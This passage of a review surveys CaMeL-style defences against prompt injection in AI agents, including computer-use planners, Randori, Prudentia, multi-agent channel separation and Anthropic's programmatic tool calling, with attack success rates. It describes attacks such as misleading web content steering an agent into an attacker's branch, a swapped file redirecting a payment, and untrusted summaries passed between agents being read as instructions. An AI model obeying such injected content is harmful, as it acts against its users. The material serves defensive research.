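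*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to that kind of work. Its planner writes a program with branches for things that might appear, such as a cookie banner on a web page. A second model describes the screen, and a third checks that description against the condition in the program. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each program was fallback steps that a given run never used.

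On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, this version kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models working in the usual way. Foerster and colleagues report pass@k, so their scores don't show how consistent the agent is. They also found that misleading content on a page could steer the agent into a branch that suited an attacker. Policies offer little help here, because the same click can close a banner or open a malicious site.

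FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, has a more flexible planner that chooses one action at a time and can read a variable's contents when necessary. Once it has read them, the harness treats the planner's context as untrusted and restricts what the agent may do next.

When a CaMeL program fails, the planner receives an error message, which CaMeL censors to keep untrusted text out, and can then write another program. Garby and colleagues warn that retrying on a live system can repeat actions, so Bob might receive the same email twice. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on simulated tools and runs it on the real ones only once it works.

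With its policies on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL. The comparison favors Randori somewhat, because it uses only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's planner can also decide in advance to trust a particular value, such as the payment details in a file the user named. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so a record of where the payment details came from couldn't show whether the bill was genuine.

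### Who writes the policies, and who approves

Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool that can do harm. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge the burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies.

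Strict policies lead to more approval requests, and users may start approving everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

A CaMeL harness can show the user a clearer approval request because it records that Bob's address came from the notes. But in the false-address example, the user's answer may be the only protection left, and it doesn't help if the user approves without reading the request.

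Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the risk. The agent could read calendars freely, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and require stronger approval before sending money. Kolluri and colleagues instead reduce the number of questions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require a consequential action, their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user once to vouch for the whole email rather than ask ten times.

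Prudentia's prompt includes worked examples that show what happens when the agent opens an untrusted variable. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. However, a user who vouches for an email vouches for everything in it, so doing this carelessly can do more damage than carelessly approving one action. The researchers also assumed that the user would approve every request on a successful run, so their results don't measure user fatigue.

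### Information that slips past the records

A program can reveal private information without copying it. If it sends an email only when the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. CaMeL can block this simple case, but Garby and colleagues found a gap in a more indirect one. CaMeL updates a variable's record only on the branch that runs, so a line that the program skips can still reveal private information.

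*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) tests the idea with computer-checked proofs. In one example program, CaMeL-style records blocked the forbidden call whatever the quarantined model answered. But for some programs, it isn't enough to record only data and not the branches the program takes. CaMeL's strict mode also records branches, but the proofs don't cover it.

The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. The first agent put a summary of untrusted data into its request to another agent, whose planner then read the summary as part of a user's instructions. They solved this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, much as Chen proposed for changing rules. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent was protected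 separately, and never with the two channels. The two-channel version completed fewer tasks, but the loss was small for the strongest models.

CaMeL checks a tool call against its policies only when the program reaches that call, so it may stop a task halfway through. *CaMeLoT* proposes using temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, to check a program before it runs. A user would then learn about a forbidden step before the agent had carried out the earlier ones.

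### Anthropic's version saves tokens

Anthropic's programmatic tool calling also keeps tool outputs in variables. *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)* (Navid, 2025) presents it as a way to reduce delays and token use. For example, to check whether 20 employees stayed within budget, Claude can write a script that looks up all their expenses and prints only the names of those who overspent. Anthropic reports that adding the feature to basic search tools improved performance on two web research benchmarks by an average of 11 percent and reduced input tokens by 24 percent.

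Unlike CaMeL's planner, Claude reads whatever the script prints and can then write another script. This lets it adapt to unexpected results, but it also lets untrusted text influence the next step. A script that prints only a total exposes Claude to much less of this text than one that prints an entire email. The harness doesn't record where values came from, and Anthropic tells developers to validate results from outside sources.

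Developers can still enforce rules, because the script pauses at every tool call until the developer's program returns a result. That program could check a spending limit or ask the user before it books flight 482. The user would have to answer within about four minutes, after which the call times out and Claude typically tries again.
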